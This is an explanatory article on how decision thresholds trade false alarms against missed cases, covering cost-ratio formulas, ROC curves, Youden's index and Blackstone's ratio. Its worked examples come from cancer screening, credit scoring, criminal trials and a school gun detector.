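# Classifier decision thresholds: the moral choice between false alarms and missed cases

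## What a threshold does to a classifier's errors

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into two groups, such as scans with and without a tumour. Most classifiers first give each case a numerical score. A higher score means that the case is more likely to be positive, that is, to belong to the group someone is looking for. A person or an organisation then picks a decision threshold and treats any case that scores at or above it as positive.

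Scores are imperfect, so nearly every threshold leads to both false alarms, which are negative cases treated as positive, and misses, which are positive cases treated as negative. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the opposite. The best threshold therefore depends on how bad each error is, which is partly a moral question. Hospitals face this question in cancer screening, police forces in facial recognition searches, and armed forces in target selection.

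### From a score to a decision

A case is treated as positive if its score reaches the threshold and as negative if it does not. Flores, Schiff and colleagues point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) that whoever applies this rule can adjust the threshold to suit the priorities of the application. Doing so leaves the classifier itself unchanged. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, compares scoring a case to estimating the chance of rain, and classifying it to deciding whether to take an umbrella. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) classes the threshold as a decision parameter, not a model parameter.

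If nobody chooses a threshold, the software often uses a default. In scikit-learn, the default for probability scores is 0.5, which suits few real uses, according to its documentation. Doctors looking for tumours would want a much lower threshold, because missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering some further tests.

The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that a score need not be a probability. Scores are calibrated if about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are positive, and likewise for every other score. An uncalibrated classifier can still rank cases well, and a threshold on its scores still works. But a threshold of 0.2 then doesn't mean "act when the chance is one in five".

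Some organisations fix the number of cases they will act on, and that number determines the threshold. A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds might give them to the ten patients with the highest scores, which Flores and colleagues call a top-K decision. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score, which can change from day to day.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can find or miss a positive case, and it can correctly pass a negative case or raise a false alarm. Different fields have their own names for these four outcomes. As Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* notes, statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error, while doctors speak of a test's sensitivity and specificity.

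A classifier flags cases that score at or above its threshold. The detection rate (also called sensitivity or the true positive rate) is the share of positive cases that it flags. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of negative cases that it flags, and specificity is 100% minus this rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Prevalence, written π, is the share of positive cases in the whole population being classified.

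Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 people, of whom 100 are positive, so π is 1%. Its owner is considering a lower threshold (A) and a higher one (B).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Positive people found | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 1,080 | 268 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 26.1% |

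The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. At threshold A more than nine in ten flags are wrong, although a false alarm rate of 10% can sound as if nine in ten were right. The difference matters to a student whose essay has been flagged by a detector of machine-written text. *DACTYL* (2025), which tests such detectors, observes that most educators want above all to avoid wrongful accusations, and that the two measures address this differently. The false alarm rate is the share of honest essays that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged essays that really are machine-written.

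Precision also depends heavily on prevalence, even when the detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were positive, threshold A would produce 900 correct flags and 900 false alarms, for a precision of 50%. If only ten were positive, it would produce nine correct flags and 999 false alarms, for a precision below 1%.

Something like the second case seems to have happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, where the schools use Omnilert software to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The state's inspector general for education found that 99% of the alerts were false, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. Guns in schools are rare enough that even a very good detector could produce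 mostly false alerts, so this figure alone doesn't show that the software is bad at telling guns from other objects. One of the false alerts had a confidence rating of 90%, according to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. With so many alerts false, a 90% rating can hardly have meant a nine-in-ten chance of a gun, unless such high ratings were very unusual.

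### Why the two errors trade off

Landy asks the reader to imagine a foggy street and a sound like footsteps. An observer combines all the evidence that someone is approaching into a single number. The number is higher on average when a person is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, and an empty street sometimes produces a higher number than an occupied one.

A classifier generally gives positive cases higher scores than negative ones, but the two ranges overlap. Within the overlap, positive and negative cases have the same scores, so no threshold can separate them. Lowering the threshold through this region catches more positive cases but also causes more false alarms. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more positive cases. If the ranges did not overlap, a threshold in the gap between them would produce no errors.

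In the simplest model both spreads are bell curves of equal width. A single number, d′ (pronounced "dee prime"), then measures how well the classifier separates the two groups. It is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the formula for computing it from any one threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

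Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The difference is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, for threshold A and 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.58, for threshold B. These are nearly equal, so A and B can be two settings of one classifier. An owner who switches between them changes the classifier's errors without making it better or worse.

The encyclopedia makes the same point with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One imaginary participant recognises 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. For another, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, and the second is just more willing to say yes. The article adds that there is no right answer to how strong a memory must be before a person says they have seen a face.

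If the scores in the bell-curve example were calibrated probabilities, a classifier with the default threshold of 0.5 would find only about 30 of the 100 positive people, with about ten false alarms. That might be sensible for some purposes, but it would be odd for a cancer screening programme.

With a better classifier, there is less to gain or lose from the choice of threshold, but someone still has to choose. Suppose engineers widen the gap between the curves from about 2.6 to 3.5 standard deviations. At the same false alarm rate of 2%, the owner would now find about 93 of the 100 people instead of 70, and miss seven. Lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate reached 10% would find about six of those seven, but it would also cause 792 more false alarms, or roughly 130 for each additional person found.

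### Where the problem was first formalised

In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run, rather than trying to show whether any single hypothesis was true. Such a rule rejects a hypothesis when a number calculated from the data exceeds a cut-off. It is rarely possible to eliminate both kinds of error, and they compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends, they wrote, on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". Radar engineers then met a form of the same problem in telling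 an aircraft's echo from random electrical noise. J. I. Marcum treated this statistically in two papers of 1947 and 1948, which Fehlner later judged definitive. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) worked out the best possible receiver for deciding between noise and signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to a defence electronics group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), psychologists soon applied the theory to human hearing and other senses. One of those psychologists, John Swets, later helped bring it into medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*.

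The Distant Early Warning Line was a chain of Arctic radars that the United States built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes its first automatic alarms, which used a meter with two needles. The radar's output moved one needle, and when it touched the other, an electrical contact closed and signalled a detection. The second needle's adjustable position was the threshold, and Naka wrote the procedure for setting it. The line had to detect a bomber with at least 99.9% certainty by the time the aircraft crossed it, which favoured a sensitive setting. But in the related air-defence network further south, false alarms could overload the telephone lines and the computer. Clark (2000), in *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection*, recalls that engineers sometimes protected the computer by cutting out any area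 with too many false targets, and so lost radar coverage there. Clark concedes that the tolerable false alarm probability was "not a sharply defined quantity", and uses one in 100,000 because the system could cope with that many false alarms. Nobody seems to have derived the figure from the harm of an undetected bomber.

### What it costs to find more people

In the running example, moving from threshold B to threshold A identifies 20 more positive people and adds 792 false alarms, or 39.6 for each additional positive person. These 812 people have scores between the two thresholds, and about 2.5% of them are positive.

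No amount of data can settle whether 40 false alarms are too many for each extra case found. A larger study could make the figure more accurate, but the answer depends on what happens to the people concerned. Many people would accept 40 if a false alarm meant a second blood test and a miss meant an untreated cancer, but far fewer would if a false alarm meant a night in a police cell. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means searching a suitcase and annoying its owner, while a miss could mean a bomb on the plane. That difference in harm is a reason to set a low threshold, but bombs are extremely rare, which is a reason to set a high one. Landy cites evidence that people are poor at choosing a threshold when one kind of case is much rarer than the other.

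The two errors also usually fall on different people. The 20 who benefit from threshold A are not among the 792 it harms. This is perhaps less troubling in medical screening, where each person can consider both risks beforehand without knowing which group they will be in. That reasoning is harder to apply to a gun detector in a school.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software in Baltimore County flagged a bag of crisps as a possible gun. Taki Allen, 16, had the bag with him outside Kenwood High School. The district's safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the principal later passed the image on, and police with guns drawn handcuffed Allen and three friends. The four sued in November 2026. In a statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert apologised for what the students went through. The company explained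 that its software sends human reviewers every object that resembles a gun, because a missed gun is "the worst possible outcome".

Most people would probably agree with this unusually plain ranking of the two errors, but it doesn't determine a threshold, because it leaves open how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one gun. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false alarms a day. Omnilert relies on human review to keep each one nearly harmless, but that evening armed police came even though the review had reached the right answer. The harm of the false alarm depended on what a principal and several police officers did after the software had finished.

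The same system had also failed to detect a gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. CBS describes that gun as hidden, so a lower threshold might not have helped. Still, a miss of this kind endangers everyone in the building, while a false alarm affects whichever student is holding something that looks like a gun.

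## How the costs of the two errors fix the threshold

Omnilert ranked a missed gun as worse than a false alarm, but did not say how much worse. If we know how much worse, and the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, we can calculate the best threshold. The rule is to choose the action with the lower expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. A "cost" can be any harm, including illness or wasted time. Elkan (2001) set out the rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer had derived the same threshold for medical treatment in 1975, and the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, know of no earlier derivation.

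### From four costs to one threshold

The derivation starts from a cost matrix, a table that rates how bad each of the four possible outcomes is. Suppose a hospital scores scans for a cancer and rates the harms to the patient as follows.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Scan passed | 0 | 30 |
| Scan flagged | 2 | 12 |

An unnecessary biopsy counts as a harm of 2. A cancer the hospital finds counts as 12, because the patient still has the disease and needs treatment, and a missed cancer counts as 30.

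Let p be the probability that a patient has cancer. Flagging the scan has an expected cost of 2(1 − p) + 12p, and passing it has an expected cost of 30p. At p = 0.2, these costs are 4 and 6, so the hospital should flag the scan. At p = 0.05, they are 2.5 and 1.5, so it should pass the scan. The two costs are equal at p = 0.1, so that is the best threshold.

The general version works the same way. Let F be the harm of a false alarm, meaning the cost of flagging a negative case minus the cost of passing it. Let M be the harm of a miss, meaning the cost of passing a positive case minus the cost of flagging it. Flagging is at least as good as passing when

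(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

and solving for p gives the threshold:

t = F / (F + M)

The cost ratio k is M divided by F, so the formula shortens to

t = 1 / (1 + k)

In the hospital's case, the cost of a false alarm (F) is 2 and the cost of a missed case (M) is 18, so the ratio M/F (k) is 9 and the threshold F/(F + M) (t) is 0.1. In Pauker and Kassirer's analysis, F was the harm of treating a healthy patient and M was the benefit of treating a sick one.

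Both harms are differences. The harm of a missed cancer, M, is how much better off the patient would have been if the hospital had found it. Someone who instead divided the 30 for a missed cancer by the 2 for a biopsy would get a ratio of 15 and set the threshold too low. If no treatment helped, M would be zero however deadly the disease, and there would be no reason to flag anyone. If false alarms did no harm, F would be zero and the best policy would be to flag everybody. Elkan therefore requires both F and M to be positive.

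### Why only one number matters

The hospital wrote down four numbers, but its threshold depends only on k. Doubling all four changes only the unit of measurement, so the threshold stays the same. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding the same amount to both entries in a column doesn't change the threshold either. If the hospital decided that cancer was worse than it had thought and added 50 to both figures in the cancer column, the threshold would stay at 0.1, because the extra 50 applies to a patient with cancer whether or not the scan is flagged.

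People can therefore agree on a threshold without agreeing on how bad cancer is, as long as they agree on how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Getting a considered answer to that question is difficult.

The formula also leaves out prevalence. For Landy's baggage screener, the rarity of bombs favored a higher threshold, while the harm a bomb would do favored a lower one. That conflict arises only when the score measures how suspicious a bag looks without accounting for how rare bombs are. A calibrated probability already accounts for that rarity by giving most bags a very low score, so only the harms determine the threshold.

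### Reading a threshold backwards

Turning the formula round gives the implied cost ratio of a threshold already in use:

k = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 0.5 implies that k is 1, so a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A threshold of 0.1 implies that k is 9, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) write in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that doctors who treat everyone with a risk of at least 0.1 accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

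In the running example of 10,000 people, a person who scores exactly at threshold A has about a 1% chance of being positive, and a person exactly at threshold B has about a 7% chance. Threshold A is therefore best for an owner who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is best for one who thinks it is about 14 times as bad. For an owner who puts the figure at 40, the best threshold is between the two, at a probability of about 2.4%.

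A threshold's implied ratio is the value of k for which that threshold would be right. It isn't evidence that anyone thinks that ratio is correct, since the threshold may be a default that nobody examined. Dominitz and Manski describe the widespread use of 0.5 as a convention. They consider it well motivated if the two errors do equal harm and the model is correct, but say that people who use it in other circumstances generally don't justify it.

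American guidelines for women without breast cancer use a calculator that predicts each woman's risk of developing it within five years. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends annual surveillance below a risk of 0.017 and some form of preventive treatment above it. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for this threshold in the documentation. It implies that leaving a woman untreated who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. That may be reasonable, since some preventive treatments are much milder than others, but patients and doctors who disagree have no stated reasoning to examine.

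### The German credit matrix

Elkan warns that people often measure the entries in a single cost matrix from different baselines. His example is the matrix published with the German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants' records for testing classifiers. Here, a positive case is an applicant who would default, and flagging an applicant means refusing the loan.

| | Would repay | Would default |
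|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 0 | 5 |
| Loan refused | 1 | 0 |

The matrix measures its two costs against different baselines. The 1 for refusing a good customer is the profit the bank would have made by lending, and the 5 for lending to a defaulter is the money it would have kept by refusing. With a single baseline, the two entries in the bottom row should be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

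Elkan checks the matrix with two groups of four applicants. The first has one applicant for each cell. The bank earns 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 worse off. In the second group, all four borrow and repay, which leaves the bank 4 better off. The bank's results differ by 8, but the matrix gives the groups total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

A consistent matrix, measured from the bank's position before it decides, has 0 for both refusals, 5 for a loan to a defaulter and −1 for a loan that the customer repays. The published matrix differs only by an extra 1 in each entry of the "would repay" column, and by Ling and Sheng's result such a change cannot affect any decision. In both matrices F is 1 and M is 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is at least 1/6, or about 17%. The extra 1 does distort comparisons between groups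 with different numbers of good customers, such as Elkan's two.

Elkan is right about the accounting, but the published matrix still gives the threshold that its figures justify. A bank would make a more damaging mistake if it counted the same money twice, by entering the forgone profit as a cost of 1 and the repaid loan as a gain of 1. F would become 2, and the threshold would rise to about 29%.

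A more serious omission, at least morally, is that every entry is a gain or loss to the bank. The formula gives the best threshold for whoever's costs are in the matrix. A person who would have repaid but cannot get a loan may have to give up a car or a business. If that loss were four times the bank's forgone profit, including it would make F 5 and the threshold 0.5.

### How rebalancing moves the threshold

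Engineers can also get the effect of a different threshold by changing the classifier's training data. When positive cases are rare, a classifier trained on the unaltered data gives few cases a probability above 0.5, so at that default threshold it misses most of the positives. To correct this, engineers often rebalance the data by deleting negative examples, duplicating positive ones, or creating artificial positives by blending real ones, a technique called SMOTE.

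Elkan proved that an engineer can give a threshold of 0.5 the same effect as a threshold t by multiplying the number of negative training examples by t/(1 − t), which equals 1/k. Keeping one negative in nine thus has the same effect as treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, gives the equivalent formula for increasing the weight of positive examples. In its credit example, a weight of 5 replaces a threshold of 1/6.

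Suppose the training data in the running example have the same mix as the population, with 99 negatives for every positive, and an engineer deletes negatives until the two groups are the same size. A score of 0.5 from the new classifier then corresponds to a true probability of 1%, which is threshold A. The threshold in the software is still 0.5, but rebalancing has raised the number of positive people found from about 30 to 90 and the number of false alarms from about ten to 990. It has also raised the implied cost ratio from 1 to 99, which is the ratio of negatives to positives in the original data. If one person in 1,000 had been positive, the same procedure would have produced a ratio of 999.

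Van den Goorbergh and colleagues observed this effect in models that predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They used the records of 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. A standard model trained on the original data, with a threshold of 0.5, correctly identified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. After rebalancing, the models identified roughly 70% to 75% of the malignant tumours and about three quarters of the benign ones. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect. Rebalancing did not make the models better at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours, and it made them greatly overestimate the risk of cancer. A doctor who took these estimates as true probabilities would refer too many women for specialist surgery.

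The harm from rebalancing may depend on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared techniques on five datasets and found that deleting negatives damaged calibration more as positives became rarer. SMOTE, which adds artificial positives, did little damage and usually improved the ranking of cases enough to justify that damage. But the formula that repairs probabilities after deletion did not work for SMOTE, because artificial examples change what a typical positive case looks like as well as how many there are. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that rebalancing is still common in clinical prediction.

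Elkan advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, through the threshold. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) support this advice in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays, in some runs weighting a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. In other runs they trained without that weighting and adjusted the predictions later. Scored by the 99-to-1 standard, the second method was about 7% better on average. Their explanation is that a heavily weighted network scores well by predicting pneumonia for almost everyone, so learning to tell patients apart improves its score very little. The advantage was smaller in the final diagnoses and disappeared for two of the four lung and heart conditions.

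### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The best-known cost ratio in law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". In a trial, a false alarm is convicting an innocent defendant, and a miss is acquitting a guilty one.

The remark can be read as a comparison of harms. If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, k is 1/10 and the threshold is 10/11, so a jury should convict when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. Many people have instead read the remark as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, and have assumed that the 91% standard would achieve that ratio. DeKay (1996) argues in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that this is a mistake. The same standard can produce any ratio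 of errors, depending on how well juries distinguish the guilty from the innocent and what share of defendants are guilty.

Imagine two towns that each try 1,000 people. Both have juries with perfectly calibrated beliefs, and both convict at 91%.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants 95% likely to be guilty (convicted) | 960 | 500 |
| Other defendants (acquitted) | 40, each 50% likely to be guilty | 500, each 80% likely to be guilty |
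| Innocent people convicted | 48 | 25 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 20 | 400 |

Town 2 acquits 16 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, while Town 1 convicts more than two innocent people for each guilty person it acquits. Yet both towns have followed Blackstone's comparison of harms in every case. The ten-to-one ratio holds only for defendants exactly at the threshold. Of 11 defendants who are each exactly 10/11 likely to be guilty, about ten are guilty and one is innocent.

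DeKay argues that the mistake is aiming for a particular ratio of errors, not using thresholds. To reach ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction, Town 1 would have to acquit about 317 of the people who are 95% likely to be guilty. That would free about 301 guilty people and spare about 16 innocent ones, or about 19 guilty for each innocent. Anyone who believes that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals should think this makes matters worse.

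American judges have used both readings. In *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan wrote that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, a comparison of harms. Justice Douglas, writing outside the court, treated Blackstone's ratio of error counts as close to a constitutional guarantee. DeKay finds that the Supreme Court has considered both kinds of ratio but has never equated them.

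Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, calls DeKay's argument unrefuted, but the argument doesn't rule out every numerical use of Blackstone's ratio. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, collect such ratios from American courts, treat them as judges' estimates of the quantities needed to calculate a standard of proof, and urge courts to tell juries the resulting percentage. The calculation is sound if the judges were comparing harms, but not if they were describing how many errors of each kind they would tolerate. A short quotation from a judgment often doesn't make clear which they meant.

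### Where the rule breaks down

The formula can give the wrong threshold when scores are not calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly the right order, and he recommends finding their thresholds by experiment. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries different thresholds on cases whose correct class is known and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The scores need only rank cases well, but someone must still supply the costs of the errors.

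Using a single threshold also assumes that each kind of error costs the same in every case. Elkan gives the counterexample of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank x, and approving a genuine one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Compared with the correct decision, a false alarm therefore costs 20 + 0.02x dollars and a miss costs 20 + x. For a $10 payment, the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is at least 40%, but for a $1,000 payment the threshold is just under 4%. The bank therefore minimizes its expected losses by refusing many large payments that are almost certainly genuine.

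The costs of the two errors also vary between patients. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the 0.017 threshold for breast cancer does not depend on a woman's age or other illnesses, which may affect how much she would gain or lose from treatment. Bowel cancer screening recommendations do vary with age. They imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for younger adults, and no screening at all above 85, when harm is likely to outweigh any benefit. Courts have reasons not to tailor thresholds in this way. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), as DeKay notes, the US Supreme Court held that a standard of proof must be fixed in advance for a whole type of proceeding, so that everyone involved knows how the risk of error will be allocated.

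Dominitz and Manski also calculate how much damage a shared threshold or a faulty model can do. They define regret as the welfare patients lose when a doctor relies on predictions and a chosen threshold instead of making the best choice given the true risks. Maximum regret is the largest such loss in any situation the doctor considers possible. In their example, a doctor can watch a patient or treat aggressively. Welfare is 1 for a healthy patient left alone, 0 for a sick patient left alone, and between 0 and 1 for anyone treated aggressively. The patients fall into four groups of equal size, and the risk of illness in each group could be anything from 0 to 1.

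With unlimited data, a correct model and the right threshold for each group, maximum regret is zero. In one version, the treatment is harsh for some groups and mild for others, so the right thresholds range from 0.9 to 0.1. If the doctor has to use one threshold for everyone, maximum regret is at least 0.28, even though every prediction is correct. A doctor with no data could keep maximum regret to 0.20 by treating the two groups for whom treatment is mild and not treating the other two.

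This result is a worst case over every possible pattern of risk, and it isn't very robust. With a sample of 40 patients, the shared threshold does slightly better than having no data, at 0.18, because random error in the estimates sometimes pushes a prediction to the correct side of a badly placed threshold. If the doctor has unlimited data and knows that risk never falls from one group to the next, the figure is 0.15.

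If the model is faulty, the threshold that the costs justify may no longer be the best one. When treatment is worth 0.5 to everyone, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. But for a doctor who wrongly assumes that risk changes in a straight line from group to group, maximum regret is 0.34 at that threshold and 0.30 at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. This makes it harder to infer from a hospital's threshold how it weighed the two errors. It might use 0.3 to compensate for a poor model, not because it judged a miss to be 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

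*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* reaches a related conclusion mathematically. If the model can represent the true probabilities, then with enough data it is best to fit it without regard to costs and set the threshold afterwards. If it can't, the best version of the model depends on the cost ratio, and the paper recommends building the costs into training. That practice did worse in the X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, since a large neural network can represent far more patterns than a simple statistical model and so benefits less from being fitted to one cost ratio. An engineer with a simple model would do well to try both methods and compare their total costs on new cases, which again requires a value for k.

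## Choosing a point on the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a classifier performs at every possible threshold, using cases whose true class is known. The scores need not be calibrated. The "receiver" in the name originally referred to a radar set.

### Drawing the curve

Provost and Fawcett give a simple way to draw the curve in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. A pen starts in the bottom-left corner of the graph, and the test cases are taken in order from the highest score to the lowest. The pen moves up a step for each positive case and right a step for each negative case. In the running example of 10,000 people, a step up is 1/100 of the graph's height and a step right is 1/9,900 of its width. If several cases share a score, the pen moves diagonally past all of them at once.

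Flagging every case at or above a threshold gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Together, these rates are the threshold's operating point on the ROC curve. The point's height is the detection rate, and its distance from the left edge is the false alarm rate. Threshold A has a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 90%, while threshold B has a false alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 70%.

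At the bottom-left corner the classifier flags nobody, and at the top-right corner it flags everybody. At the top-left corner it classifies everyone correctly. The diagonal from bottom left to top right shows the expected results of flagging people at random.

### Lines of equal cost

The curve shows which operating points are available, but choosing among them takes the prevalence and the cost ratio. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs k, the average cost per person is

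cost = πk × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

Two operating points cost the same if the extra detections at one of them exactly pay for its extra false alarms:

πk × (difference in detection rate) = (1 − π) × (difference in false alarm rate)

Rearranging gives the slope of a line through equally costly points:

slope = (1 − π) / (πk)

Lines nearer the top-left corner represent less harm from errors. The best operating point is where a line with this slope, lowered from above the curve without turning, first touches it. Provost and Fawcett consider a population with five negatives for every positive. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the slope is 5, and the line touches a steep part of the curve where false alarms are few. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the line touches a flatter part further to the right.

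In the running example, the slope between B and A is 20/8, or 2.5. At 1% prevalence, the equal-cost lines have a slope of 99/k, so A is better only if 99/k is below 2.5, or k is above 39.6. This is also the number of extra false alarms for each additional person found when moving from B to A.

An owner can choose without knowing the exact value of k, and should prefer B whether k is 5 or 35. Provost and Fawcett recommend checking a range of values. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, so k is between 10 and 25. The same classifier is best throughout that range, and only its threshold needs fine adjustment.

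Curves drawn from real data often have dents, and the sliding line cannot touch the points inside them. It can touch only points on the convex hull, the path a string would follow if stretched over the top of the curve from end to end. Suppose a third threshold had a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 6%. The owner could do better by tossing a coin for each person to choose between thresholds A and B. On average, this would find 80% of positive people with the same 6% false alarm rate. But the owner doesn't need a coin toss to minimize the expected cost of deciding who gets a biopsy. Provost and Fawcett prove that a corner of the hull always has the lowest expected cost, so for any value of k, either A or B is at least as good as the mixture.

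*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) explains that the slope at any point on a smooth curve equals the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the score at that point is among positive cases than among negative ones. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the line touches the curve where the score is 1/(1 + k), the threshold that the cost formula gives.

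### Rules that seem to need no cost ratio

Medical researchers often choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* calls this one of the oldest and most widely used methods. The index is 80 percentage points at threshold A and 68 at B. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, no threshold has a higher index than A.

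At the index's highest point, a small move along the curve changes both rates equally, so the slope is 1. Setting (1 − π)/(πk) to 1 gives

k = (1 − π) / π

which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Rebalancing the training data to equal numbers, with a default threshold of 0.5, produced the same ratio.

Youden thought that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the population is positive. The index gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which are percentages of different groups. In the running example, one percentage point of the detection rate is one person and one percentage point of the false alarm rate is 99 people, so the index counts one missed case as much as 99 false alarms.

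Smits imagines a test with three possible thresholds and a decision maker who thinks the two errors equally bad. The highest threshold is then best at 25% prevalence, and the middle one at 75%. Maximizing Youden's index gives the middle threshold at both prevalences, which amounts to treating a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm at 25% prevalence and a third as bad at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist weighing a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

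Smits offers a partial defence. A high ratio could be sensible for a rare disease if a positive screening result leads only to a doctor's appointment, while a lower one could be justified for a common disease if a positive result leads straight to invasive treatment. This argument supports lowering the ratio as prevalence rises, but it gives no reason for k to be 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

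De Paula and colleagues used antibody data for the virus that causes Covid-19 to compare thresholds chosen by Youden's index with thresholds based on prevalence and the stated harm of each type of error. The second set reduced the estimated harm from errors by up to 63%. These thresholds were bound to do well on this measure because they were chosen to minimise it, but the gap is large.

Another popular rule is to choose the point nearest the top-left corner. *UCtracker*, which presents a machine-learning test for cancers of the urinary tract, treats this as equivalent to maximising Youden's index, but the two rules can pick different thresholds. Suppose one threshold has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and another has rates of 80% and 20%. Youden's index is higher for the first, at 65 points against 60, but the second is nearer the corner. In a population of 10,000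 with 1% prevalence, the second threshold would detect ten more cases and cause 1,485 more false alarms, so it is better only if k is above 148.5.

The corner rule does not imply a fixed ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed case. At the point on a smooth curve nearest the corner, the slope equals the false alarm rate divided by the share of positive cases missed. The implied cost ratio therefore depends on the shape of the curve as well as on prevalence, and engineers could change it just by improving the classifier.

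A third method is to set the threshold so that the number of people flagged matches the number who have the condition. False alarms and misses are then about equal in number, but the threshold doesn't treat them as equally bad. In the running example, it would find about 50 of the 100 positive people and raise about 50 false alarms, yet its implied cost ratio would be nearly 4, because a ratio of error counts is not a ratio of harms, as with Blackstone's ten guilty persons. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* uses this method with a test of memory and thinking, and recommends it for estimating how common impairment is, but not for screening or diagnosis.

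### When the budget sets the threshold

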